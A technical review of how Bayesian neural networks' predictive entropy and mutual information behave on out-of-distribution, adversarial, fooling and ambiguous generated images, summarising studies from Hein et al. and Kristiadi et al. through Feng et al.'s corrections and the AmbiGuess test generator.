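Nobody knows p(x) for real photographs, so we can't check directly whether disagreement tracks it. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022), Ancell, Bennett and colleagues avoided this problem by generating four-pixel images from a known distribution. They drew each pixel's brightness v independently with density 6v(1 − v), which is highest at mid-grey. An image's density is the product of its four pixel densities, so it is 5.06 when all the pixels are mid-grey and 0.0066 when all have a brightness of 0.05.

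The label was a weighted sum of the pixels plus noise. Ancell and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on 5,000 of these images by variational inference and measured the standard deviation of its predictions on 3,000 images taken from an even grid. On average, the standard deviation fell as the density rose, a relation they call approximately inverse.

This supports the assumption, but the uncertainty could also rise simply with distance from the average image. The density in this dataset falls steadily from the centre outwards, so improbable images are also far from the average. Even a simple Bayesian linear regression becomes less certain away from the average input, whether or not there are data in between. The two-ring dataset separates the two explanations because its centre is empty, and the ReLU networks failed there.

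Ancell and colleagues also used 40 × 40 synthetic images of a bright spot on a noisy background, with a network that predicted the spot's strength. Disagreement increased as they randomly turned more pixels black or white. The gap between clean and corrupted images widened as the training set grew from 100 to 60,000 images, so extra data improved detection, whereas in the two-hypothesis example it removed all uncertainty. Photographs were harder to detect, and the network failed to flag a sizeable share of them even when they completely replaced the synthetic images.

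### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

A single ReLU network is typically confident far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the predicted probability of some class arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and its raw scores are linear within each region, f(x) = Vx + a. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region. The score of class k there is α(V_k · x) + a_k, so the gaps between the scores grow linearly with α. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. The only condition is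 that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider very weak for a trained network. In networks built from RBF units, by contrast, the probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range. Two MNIST-sized images with pixels between 0 and 1 can't be more than 28 units apart, since √784 = 28. The same limit holds for a decoded digit or a sample from a generator. Hein and colleagues note that a network can still be highly confident on images within the range, but their proof does not show where in that range this happens.

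The theorem affects how entropy behaves in a Bayesian network because each posterior sample is a ReLU network. Far enough from the training data, nearly every sampled network assigns some class a probability near 1, so expected entropy approaches zero. Predictive entropy is then almost entirely mutual information, and its value depends on how the sampled networks' predictions are split among the classes.

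### How much averaging limits the confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that averaging a two-class ReLU network's predictions over a distribution of weights keeps its confidence below a limit that is less than 1. A Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough, and the earlier layers can stay fixed.

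The last layer computes a raw score, or logit, w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features from the earlier layers. If w is Gaussian, the logit is Gaussian too, with some mean m and variance v. A standard approximation to the averaged probability is

p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the distance d. The mean then grows as a·d and the variance as b·d², for some constants a and b. The 1 under the root becomes negligible and d cancels, so the confidence tends to

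sigmoid(a / √(πb/8))

The table shows the confidence for a = 2. The column b = 0 is a single network with no weight uncertainty.

| Distance d | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.944 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.689 |
| limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.690 |

With b = 1, the limit is about 0.96 and the entropy there is only 0.17, out of a maximum of 0.693, so a threshold that flags only evenly split predictions would miss such an input. With b = 16, the limit is about 0.69 and the entropy is 0.62, close to the maximum.

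Far from the training data, each posterior sample gives the first class a probability near 1 or near 0, depending on whether its logit slopes up or down. The average probability therefore approaches the share of samples whose logit slopes up. The slopes have mean a and variance b, so this share is 97.7% for b = 1 and 69.1% for b = 16, close to the values from the approximation.

Confidence also rises with distance in every column. For b = 1, entropy falls from 0.43 at d = 1 to 0.17 in the limit. The theorem therefore puts an upper bound on the network's confidence, but doesn't ensure that confidence falls as the input moves away from the training data.

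A wider prior on the weights increases b, which lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior's variance to give high confidence on familiar validation images and low confidence on random noise. They then tested on noise images with pixel values multiplied by a large factor, so the tuning made a good result more likely. For a classifier of two similar MNIST digits, average confidence on noise multiplied by 100 fell from 100% for the single network to 67.5%. For two CIFAR-10 classes, it fell from 98.9% to 50.6%.

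The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method's average confidence was 17.4% with the ten CIFAR-10 classes but 99.9% with the ten MNIST digits. A Gaussian over all the layers reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), removes the remaining confidence by adding a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features. Without it, the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to d, so their ratio settles at a constant. The Gaussian process's variance grows as d³, so with it the ratio shrinks as 1/√d and the probability tends to 0.5, or to 1/C with C classes. If we add a variance of d³ to the example with a = 2 and b = 1, confidence is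 0.58 at d = 100 and 0.51 at d = 10,000.

The extension works on an already trained network and leaves its mean prediction unchanged. But correct behaviour infinitely far from the training data doesn't always help with ordinary images. In a version that also uses the network's hidden features, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9% on MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10.

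### What approximate inference changes

Practical methods don't sample from the exact posterior, and their errors can reduce disagreement or spread it across all inputs. Variational methods usually cover only one of the posterior's many peaks, so they underestimate disagreement wherever networks near the other peaks would predict something different.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on modern networks to produce a reference for judging such errors. HMC treats a weight setting as a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior, and a single sample can require tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They spread the work over 512 specialised processors. The predictions of deep ensembles were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were.

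Variational inference can also fail in the other direction, because of the penalty that keeps the fitted distribution close to the prior. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and an independent Gaussian for each weight. The penalty is a sum over all the neurons, so in a very wide network it outweighs the data and the fitted distribution collapses to the prior. The network then learns almost nothing, and its uncertainty can't be used to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

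Practitioners avoid the collapse by multiplying the penalty by a factor η below 1. Huix and colleagues show that wide networks need such a factor, scaled to the numbers of neurons and training examples. They also warn that, unlike a true posterior, the resulting distribution doesn't narrow as data accumulate, so its spread should be interpreted cautiously.

Weakening the prior's influence in this way is a form of tempering. The simplest form raises the whole posterior to the power 1/T and rescales it. A temperature T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated around its peaks. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the covariance by T. In the two-class example, T = 1/16 would change b from 16 to 1 and raise the limiting confidence from 0.69 to 0.96, without any new data. Some researchers had found that cold posteriors predict better, but Izmailov and colleagues got near-optimal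 performance from HMC without tempering. They attribute most of the reported benefit to data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

### Accurate posteriors can do badly under covariate shift

The HMC networks detected out-of-distribution inputs well but were surprisingly bad at classifying familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) examined why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the HMC average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network, but on heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network. On MNIST digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

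They explain the failure with pixels that never vary. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, which is encoded as zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the training loss. Its posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and each posterior sample gives it a random value from that prior. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights instead pushes the weight towards zero.

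The difference appears when normally black corner pixels turn white. If 100 of them do and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1, the input to each first-layer neuron shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. This shift differs from one posterior sample to the next, while the conventional network is unaffected. Izmailov and colleagues show that any linear dependency among the input features, of which a constantly black pixel is the simplest case, causes the same problem.

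Random weights that reduce accuracy can also help detect out-of-distribution inputs, because they make the posterior samples give different predictions when an input varies in a way the training data never did. If a decoder left a grey haze around a digit, HMC samples might give different predictions for the digit, while the members of a deep ensemble could all be unaffected by the haze and give the same prediction. The disagreement is useful if the user wants to flag the image, but not if they want to classify the digit.

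Cold posteriors did not solve the accuracy problem. At a temperature of 0.01, they improved accuracy under some kinds of noise, reduced it when brightness changed or stripes were added, and made little difference on average. HMC itself may also be inaccurate away from the data. On the CIFAR-10 test set, independent runs largely agreed. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, a standard check found little more variation between runs than within them. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared the same runs on corrupted images and found accuracy differences of up to 8%, which suggests that each run had explored a different part of the posterior.

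Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy with a new prior that gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training images don't vary. Changes in those directions then have little effect on the networks' predictions. The prior should also make predictions vary less between networks on images with such changes, so a detector based on entropy would be more likely to miss those images.

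## How does entropy respond to interpolated, decoded and adversarial images?

In 2018, Smith and Gal tested entropy on three kinds of generated input: blends of two digits, decoded digits and adversarial photographs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and almost any random setting of them looks like static. The settings that look like digits form a thin, curved surface, called the image manifold, within the space of all possible images. Smith and Gal hypothesized that adversarial images lie off this surface. Such images would be unlike the network's training data, so a Bayesian network should assign them high uncertainty.

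### Blends of two digits

In the first experiment, Smith and Gal interpolated in small steps between two test digits of different classes, using two methods. Blending the pixels produces an image of both digits overlaid, which is off the manifold because people don't write digits that way. Blending the digits' autoencoder codes and decoding the results produces single shapes, which Smith and Gal assumed stay close to the manifold.

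Predictive entropy rose wherever the image became ambiguous, for both pixel blends and decoded images. Mutual information, the part of entropy that measures disagreement between posterior samples, peaked clearly for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant for the decoded images.

Smith and Gal then took 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes and computed predictive entropy and mutual information for the image halfway between the two digits in each pair. Mutual information had very different distributions for the two kinds of blend, but entropy did not separate them.

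A likely reason is that MNIST contains badly written digits that resemble a decoded blend, so every posterior sample has learned to split its prediction on such shapes. No training image resembles a double exposure, so the samples extrapolate differently. The averaged prediction is spread out in both cases.

Entropy also flags harmless ambiguous digits. Smith and Gal suspect that earlier researchers had not noticed this because their test sets contained too few such digits. The result depends on the assumption that the decoder produces plausible digits. If it produces a smear instead, the decoded blend is off the manifold too.

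### A map of decoded images

For the second experiment, Smith and Gal used their autoencoder with two-number codes, so each point on a plane could be decoded into an image. They decoded points across the plane, gave each image to a dropout network and shaded the plane by the network's uncertainty. The codes of the training digits formed clusters on the plane, roughly one for each class.

Entropy was high in bands between neighbouring clusters, where the decoded images resemble digits but could belong to either class. Mutual information was low in these bands, as it was everywhere else near the training data.

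Far from the clusters, the decoder produced images that were essentially nonsense. Predictive entropy was high for many of them, but the entropy map also had "holes", regions where the network confidently classified nonsense, such as the meaningless image it took for a 2. Mutual information flagged even less of the nonsense. It was low in every hole in the entropy map, and also in large regions far from any training data where entropy was high. In those regions, the posterior samples agreed on a spread-out prediction.

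Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout, whose samples all stay near one solution. They trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled their predictions. Even a small ensemble visibly shrank the holes. They caution that such an ensemble approximates the posterior well only if the posterior has many peaks of similar probability and training reaches each about equally often.

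In a follow-up, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) tested whether better inference would remove the holes. They replaced dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate sampling method, and found no holes on the map. An ensemble of dropout networks came closer to the HMC result than a single dropout network did, but still left some holes. An ensemble of ordinary networks left larger holes than the dropout ensemble did.

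Gal and Smith also built a set of decoded images with known probability density. They kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian bump on each code, and decoded 5,000 samples from the resulting distribution. On a grid of decoded images, mutual information from HMC rose steadily as the density fell.

These results suggest that the holes come largely from dropout's crude approximation of the posterior. But the map is a two-dimensional surface in 784-dimensional space, and it contains only images this decoder can produce. D'Angelo and Henning found that even an exact posterior could be confident about images that barely looked like digits, so there may be holes elsewhere even if the map has none.

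Gal and Smith also prove that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if its predictions stay the same under every transformation that preserves the true label, and if its uncertainty rises quickly enough outside small neighbourhoods of the training data. The proof does not show that any real network meets these conditions. The second condition is itself in dispute, since whether uncertainty rises away from the data depends on the prior.

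### Fooling images

"Fooling images" are meaningless images that a network classifies confidently. The name comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), who used a program that repeatedly altered images and kept those with the highest confidence. For a single network trained on MNIST, every run soon produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. With ten labels, that confidence limits the entropy to about 0.001, out of a maximum of 2.303.

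A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes was harder to fool with irregular pixel noise, on which its median confidence was 22%. Its median confidence on regular patterns was 88%, similar to the figure for natural photographs. Many of these patterns contained features typical of the class, such as the orange of a starfish and the blue of water in the "starfish" image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image needs only features that distinguish a class from the others and doesn't have to look like a complete object.

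Nguyen and colleagues retrained MNIST networks with the fooling images as an extra class, but the search kept finding new images that fooled the retrained networks. They also found images to which two networks, trained identically except for their random starting weights, both gave at least 99.99% confidence. When two such networks choose the same label, averaging their predictions gives low entropy and almost no mutual information. An ensemble can therefore shrink the regions where fooling images get low entropy, but it doesn't remove them all.

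### Adversarial cats and dogs

Smith and Gal's third experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a large image network trained on other photographs, replaced its final layer, and applied dropout only to the layers they retrained. Each prediction averaged 20 dropout passes. They tested whether the scores could separate adversarial photographs from ordinary ones, some of which had random noise added.

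The three attacks were the fast gradient method, which changes the image in one step, and the basic iterative and momentum iterative methods, which take several smaller steps. The table gives the results at strength 5, where the strength setting limits how much any pixel can change.

| Attack | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 90% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
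| Momentum iterative | 92% | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Fast gradient | 56% | 0.426 | 0.557 |

An AUROC of 0.071 means entropy was lower for the adversarial photograph than for the ordinary one in 93% of pairs. With dropout switched off, entropy from the same network had an AUROC of 0.322 on this attack, so averaging over posterior samples made entropy a worse detector. Doubling the strength of the attacks barely changed the results.

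### Why an attack lowers entropy

An attack usually tries to raise the probability of a wrong label or lower that of the right one. Probabilities sum to one, so as one label approaches certainty, the others approach zero and entropy falls. Smith and Gal describe this as a side effect of the attack. With two labels, entropy first rises and then falls as the wrong label gains probability:

| Average probability of the wrong label | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
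|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.056 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.056 | 0.008 |

An attack leaves entropy near its maximum if it stops just after the label changes, but if it continues, it can leave the network more certain than it was about the original photograph. Gal and Smith recorded both stages when they attacked a single ordinary network on decoded digits. At the lower of two strengths, the attack changed 52% of the labels and average entropy was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for random noise of the same size. At twice that strength, it changed 97% of the labels and average entropy was 0.03.

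Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it must be low when entropy is low. If the wrong label has an average probability of 0.999, mutual information is at most 0.008. An attack that produces a confident mistake therefore also makes mutual information low, even if the attacker does not target it.

Mutual information can be higher for adversarial images than for ordinary ones while entropy is lower. If every dropout pass gives an ordinary photograph a 0.7 probability of being a cat, its entropy is 0.611 and its mutual information is zero. If half the passes give an adversarial photograph a 0.99 probability of being a dog and the other half give it 0.85, its entropy is 0.279 and its mutual information is 0.039. Smith and Gal explain their results similarly, suggesting that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network.

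Flagging low entropy instead of high entropy would raise the AUROC from 0.071 to 0.929, but would give only 0.574 for the fast gradient attack, little better than chance. It would also flag clear, ordinary photographs that the network classifies confidently, and miss unfamiliar images with high entropy. To decide whether to flag low or high entropy, the user would have to know which attack to expect, and an attacker could choose a different attack.

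### Errors in the cats-and-dogs experiment

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code for this experiment and found three errors. The network used statistics from the test batch in its calculations, so an image's score could depend on the other images processed with it. The code cropped the noisy photographs incorrectly. It also applied the softmax function twice, which can make an attack weaker than intended. As a result, the network accepted the noisy photographs and rejected the clean and adversarial ones, which made detection look better than it was.

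Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the test. They rejected the most uncertain photographs first and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy would have been expected to rise if the rejected photographs were mostly adversarial, but it stayed flat or fell. Detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

The AUROC values in the table above are therefore unreliable, including the very low ones for entropy. The explanation of why confident mistakes have low entropy doesn't depend on the faulty code, but the apparent advantage of mutual information does. Gal and Smith used the same set-up with a different network and reported mutual information AUROCs of 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five. The same errors may have affected those figures.

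An earlier paper, *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017), was also optimistic. It concluded that Bayesian networks are uncertain about adversarial images, much as they are about images with random noise. Feng and colleagues object that it analysed only weak, single-step attacks on MNIST.

Their own experiments show how much attack strength matters. They mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected those with the highest entropy first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every adversarial one wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all clean images first scores 12.5%.

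| Network and dataset | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, MNIST | 86.7% | 63.2% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| HMC, Fashion-MNIST | 76.2% | 47.7% |
| Dropout, Fashion-MNIST | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% |

Entropy was useful for detecting images from the single-step attack. Against the multi-step attack, the dropout networks mostly rejected clean images, even though this attack aimed only to change the label and ignored uncertainty. HMC did better but fell below 50% on Fashion-MNIST.

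Gal and Smith found HMC networks hard to attack. On their decoded digits, an attack changed 14% of the labels, only slightly more than the 10% that random noise changed. But in Feng and colleagues' test, an HMC network classified only 0.6% of the attacked MNIST digits correctly. The two studies used different images and attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the later result shows that accurate inference alone doesn't make a network robust.

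### Recent evidence on the direction of the effect

Recent studies have found that standard adversarial attacks can raise or lower entropy. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, compared seven types of attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of the adversarial images had low entropy. Stronger attacks tended to produce lower entropy, while some weaker ones left it high. Low entropy went with a low error rate on clean images, but the error rate on adversarial images was high even when entropy was very low.

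*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible labels. Under each of three attacks, CLIP's accuracy and entropy both fell on most of 16 datasets.

Other classifiers became less certain under attack. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, a 2025 paper on detecting landmines and other unexploded weapons, reports much higher uncertainty on attacked images that the network misclassified. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on defending camera-based systems, found that several types of attack consistently raised entropy above its clean-image value of 0.23. Its classifier uses evidential learning, which predicts a distribution over the label probabilities instead of sampling weights.

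The way a network is trained can also affect its entropy on adversarial images. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, with conventionally trained ones. Under attack, the reinforcement-trained classifier had higher entropy, even when its answer was wrong. The paper attributes this to smaller and less stable gradients, which make it harder for an attack to raise the wrong label's score.

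### Attacks on the uncertainty score itself

An attacker who knows that a system filters by entropy can try to change the entropy directly. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested this on a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST by variational inference. Without an attack, digits had low entropy and images of letters had higher entropy, so a filter could separate them. Small changes to the images could nearly remove this difference, either by raising the entropy of the digits or by lowering that of the letters. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. Under attack, the filter no longer kept mainly digits from a mixed set of digits and letters, and accuracy on the images it kept dropped sharply at every threshold.

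Feng and colleagues obtained similar results when they altered only the unfamiliar images. They tested networks trained on MNIST with Fashion-MNIST clothing images, using the same average accuracy measure as before. All four inference methods scored about 84% without an attack. When an attack lowered the networks' uncertainty on the clothing images, the three approximate methods scored between 15% and 20% and HMC scored 47%, all worse than random rejection.

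Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, point out that an attack that lowers uncertainty lets a doubtful input avoid human inspection, while one that raises it can overwhelm the people who check flagged cases. They measure a network's vulnerability by the range of entropy values an attacker can reach with a limited change to the image. Their theory and their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest that adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, narrows this range. They argue that such training makes a network less confident to begin with.

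*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) gives less favourable evidence for adversarial training. An adversarially trained model resisted standard attacks, but attacks aimed at entropy exposed its poor calibration. A Bayesian defence in the same paper gave more stable predictions.

Lu and colleagues retrained CLIP on attacked images with a penalty designed to preserve its uncertainty as well as its accuracy. This reduced the false confidence. When they used stronger attacks in training, however, average accuracy on unaltered images fell from 64.5% to 45.2%, while average accuracy under a multi-step attack rose from almost zero to 22.5%.

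## Can entropy tell an ambiguous generated input from an invalid one?

Software testers also create images that classifiers get wrong, but they do it to find faults before a classifier is used. They make these images with programs called test generators. They also study supervisors, scores such as predictive entropy that flag predictions a system should distrust.

A supervisor is more useful if it shows why a prediction is doubtful. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of software that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a scan is ambiguous, the software can report a probability, which helps the patient decide whether to have more tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound scan, the software should raise an alert and make no prediction.

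### How often generated tests are valid

A test generator usually starts from an image with a known label, such as a handwritten 5, and changes it until the classifier gives a different label. It counts the new label as a mistake, assuming the image still shows a 5. But the image may no longer show any digit, or it may now show a clear 6, in which case the classifier is right to label it 6.

Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked this assumption for five generators in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They used MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers from SVHN, and photographs in a thousand classes from ImageNet. Two generators changed pixels directly, two worked inside a generative model, and one redrew digits as adjustable curves. An image counted as valid if people could confidently give it one of the task's labels.

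Two automated validators and 220 people judged whether the images were valid. Each validator was an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training images. Such a network reconstructs familiar images accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly, so the validators rejected any image with a large reconstruction error. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two people disagreed.

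The validators accepted 84% of the images and matched the human verdict on 78%. Some of their errors were systematic. One of the pixel-changing generators, DeepXplore, alters brightness and adds patches of noise. People accepted 75 of its MNIST images and rejected 18. The two validators rejected 65 and 60 of those 75, but both accepted all 18 of the others. Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to backgrounds that were no longer fully black, which people ignore. The brightness changes also made some images almost entirely black or white. An almost black image is easy to rebuild, which may explain some of the wrong acceptances.

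On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, because their autoencoders had learned so many textures and shapes from the dataset that they could rebuild almost anything. One generator, Sinvad, had produced 20 of the images by altering the codes of a generative model. The human judges agreed on only ten of these 20, and they rejected four of those ten as not showing any real object.

Valid images often lost their intended label. On the house numbers, only 38% of valid images kept their label on average. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. On MNIST, almost all the digits from the two generators that used generative models were valid, but little more than half of the valid ones kept their label.

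Newer generative models reduce the problem on photographs but don't remove it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of model using 364 human judges. With large changes, a diffusion-based generator produced 73 pizza images that an ImageNet classifier appeared to misclassify. Judges accepted all 73 as valid, and 63 still showed pizza. For teddy bears, judges accepted 82 of 87 images, but only 46 still showed a teddy bear. On MNIST, an autoencoder-based generator produced 99 apparent mistakes. Judges accepted 73 of these as digits, but only 36 still showed the original digit, so they confirmed only about a third of the apparent mistakes.

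The way these generators search makes entropy a poor guide to what went wrong. Maryam and colleagues' program repeatedly lowers the difference between the intended label's probability and the highest probability of any other label, and stops once the difference is negative. It therefore tends to return images just past the point where two labels are equally probable. If the classifier gives "5" a probability of 0.48 and "6" a probability of 0.52, the entropy is 0.692, almost the two-label maximum. The image could be a blend of 5 and 6, a clear 6 or a shapeless smear. Weiss and colleagues similarly distinguish the boundary between two predicted labels, which depends on the classifier, from ambiguity, which depends only on the task.

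### High-entropy images in the MNIST test set

Weiss and colleagues call an image truly ambiguous if more than one label has a nonzero probability of being correct. To test whether high-entropy images are ambiguous in this sense, they ran a standard classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test digits and looked through the 300 with the highest entropy. They judged only 18 (6%) possibly ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly ambiguous.

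Some of the other 282 images were invalid, and others were ordinary, unambiguous digits that the classifier failed to recognise with confidence. The selection was subjective, and the entropy came from a single network. Averaging over posterior samples would not necessarily remove the ordinary digits from the list, because if most samples give a clear digit high entropy, the averaged prediction will have high entropy too.

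Eighteen images are too few to test a supervisor, so Weiss and colleagues built a generator for ambiguous ones.

### How AmbiGuess works

Their generator, AmbiGuess, decodes images from codes that lie between two classes. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the codes between 0s and 7s may represent 4s, so an image decoded from halfway between a 0 and a 7 could be a clear 4. AmbiGuess avoids this by training separate autoencoders for each pair of classes.

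1. Train an autoencoder on two digits only, such as 1 and 7, with codes of two numbers. A second network, the discriminator, pushes the codes of each digit into a separate cluster. With clusters centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), for example, the space around (0, 0) is almost empty.
2. Divide the space between the clusters into a grid. Use the discriminator to estimate the probability of each digit at the centre of every cell, and drop cells where one digit is much more probable.
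3. Choose among the remaining cells at random, favouring those where a small change in the code changes the decoded image most. This makes the images more varied.
4. Decode a random code from the chosen cell and label the image with the discriminator's two probabilities. Discard test images if these differ by more than 0.25, and training images if they differ by more than 0.4.

An image labelled 0.6 for "1" and 0.4 for "7" could enter the test set, but one labelled 0.65 and 0.35 could only be used for training. Ten classes give 45 pairs, and Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each pair, discarding any that failed quality checks. They made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

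They reviewed 300 random images from each test set. Few of the digits were bad, though one was plainly a 0 with a barely visible line inside it. Most pairs of clothing classes have no realistic halfway form, and the generator usually overlaid one item on the other.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, were more critical of the digits. They describe most as overlays of about half the pixels from each of two digits, unlike anything a person would write. They also found that the training and test sets shared images.

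### The circularity of AmbiguousMNIST

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) introduced an earlier dataset, AmbiguousMNIST, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They blended the codes of two digits, decoded the results and labelled them with an existing classifier. They then used mutual information to remove images on which an ensemble disagreed, and entropy to select a range of ambiguity.

Weiss and colleagues object that this makes the dataset circular as a test of uncertainty scores. An ambiguous image on which the ensemble disagreed would never have entered the dataset. If a later experiment finds low mutual information on AmbiguousMNIST, the filter may be part of the reason. Scores similar to mutual information have an advantage on these images, and scores that work differently may have a disadvantage. AmbiGuess doesn't use an uncertainty score to choose its images, although its labels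 still depend on a trained network.

The selection also didn't ensure that the images were ambiguous. According to Weiss and colleagues, 37% of them have only one possible label. Pavlovic and colleagues had about six people relabel each image in a sample of 2,484. The most popular label differed from the original for about 33% of the sample, compared with 3% in a similar sample of ordinary MNIST digits. Everyone agreed on the label for 19%. Pavlovic and colleagues chose the sample to include easy, hard and ambiguous cases, so their percentages may not hold for the whole dataset.

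Researchers still rely on AmbiguousMNIST. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes Dirty-MNIST, which includes it, as the main standard for testing whether Bayesian networks separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. According to the paper, a good network should give the ambiguous images high entropy and almost no mutual information, which is the pattern the filtering favours.

### Sixteen scores on four kinds of input

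Weiss and colleagues tested how well 16 supervisors distinguish ordinary test images from four kinds of difficult input. The ambiguous images came from AmbiGuess. The adversarial images came from four standard attacks, and the corrupted images had changes, such as noise, that leave the label intact. The invalid images were clothing for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothing classifiers. They used four network architectures and trained each five times.

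Two of the scores in the table below don't use the classifier's probabilities. The autoencoder score is the reconstruction error that the automated validators also use. The surprise score compares an image's activations a, the values computed inside the classifier, with those of training images that have the same predicted label. If these have mean μ and covariance Σ, the score is the Mahalanobis distance

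√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training activations vary little. The AUROCs for the digit classifiers were as follows.

| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
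| Surprise | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Entropy was best at detecting ambiguous digits, but it also tended to be higher for the other three kinds of input than for ordinary digits, so a threshold on entropy would flag a mixture of all four. Averaging over dropout samples made little difference. The entropy of a single network had an AUROC of 0.97 for ambiguous digits and 0.79, 0.78 and 0.79 for the other three.

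Mutual information did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly either. If it measured only a lack of knowledge, its AUROC on familiar ambiguous digits would be close to 0.5, but it was 0.87, higher than on clothing. The softmax function may partly explain this, because the same difference in raw scores changes a split prediction much more than a confident one. For example, two posterior samples might differ by 1 in the gap between their scores for "1" and "7". With gaps of −0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities of "1" are 0.38 and 0.62, and mutual information is 0.030. With gaps of 6.5 and 7.5, both probabilities exceed 0.998, and mutual information is 0.0001.

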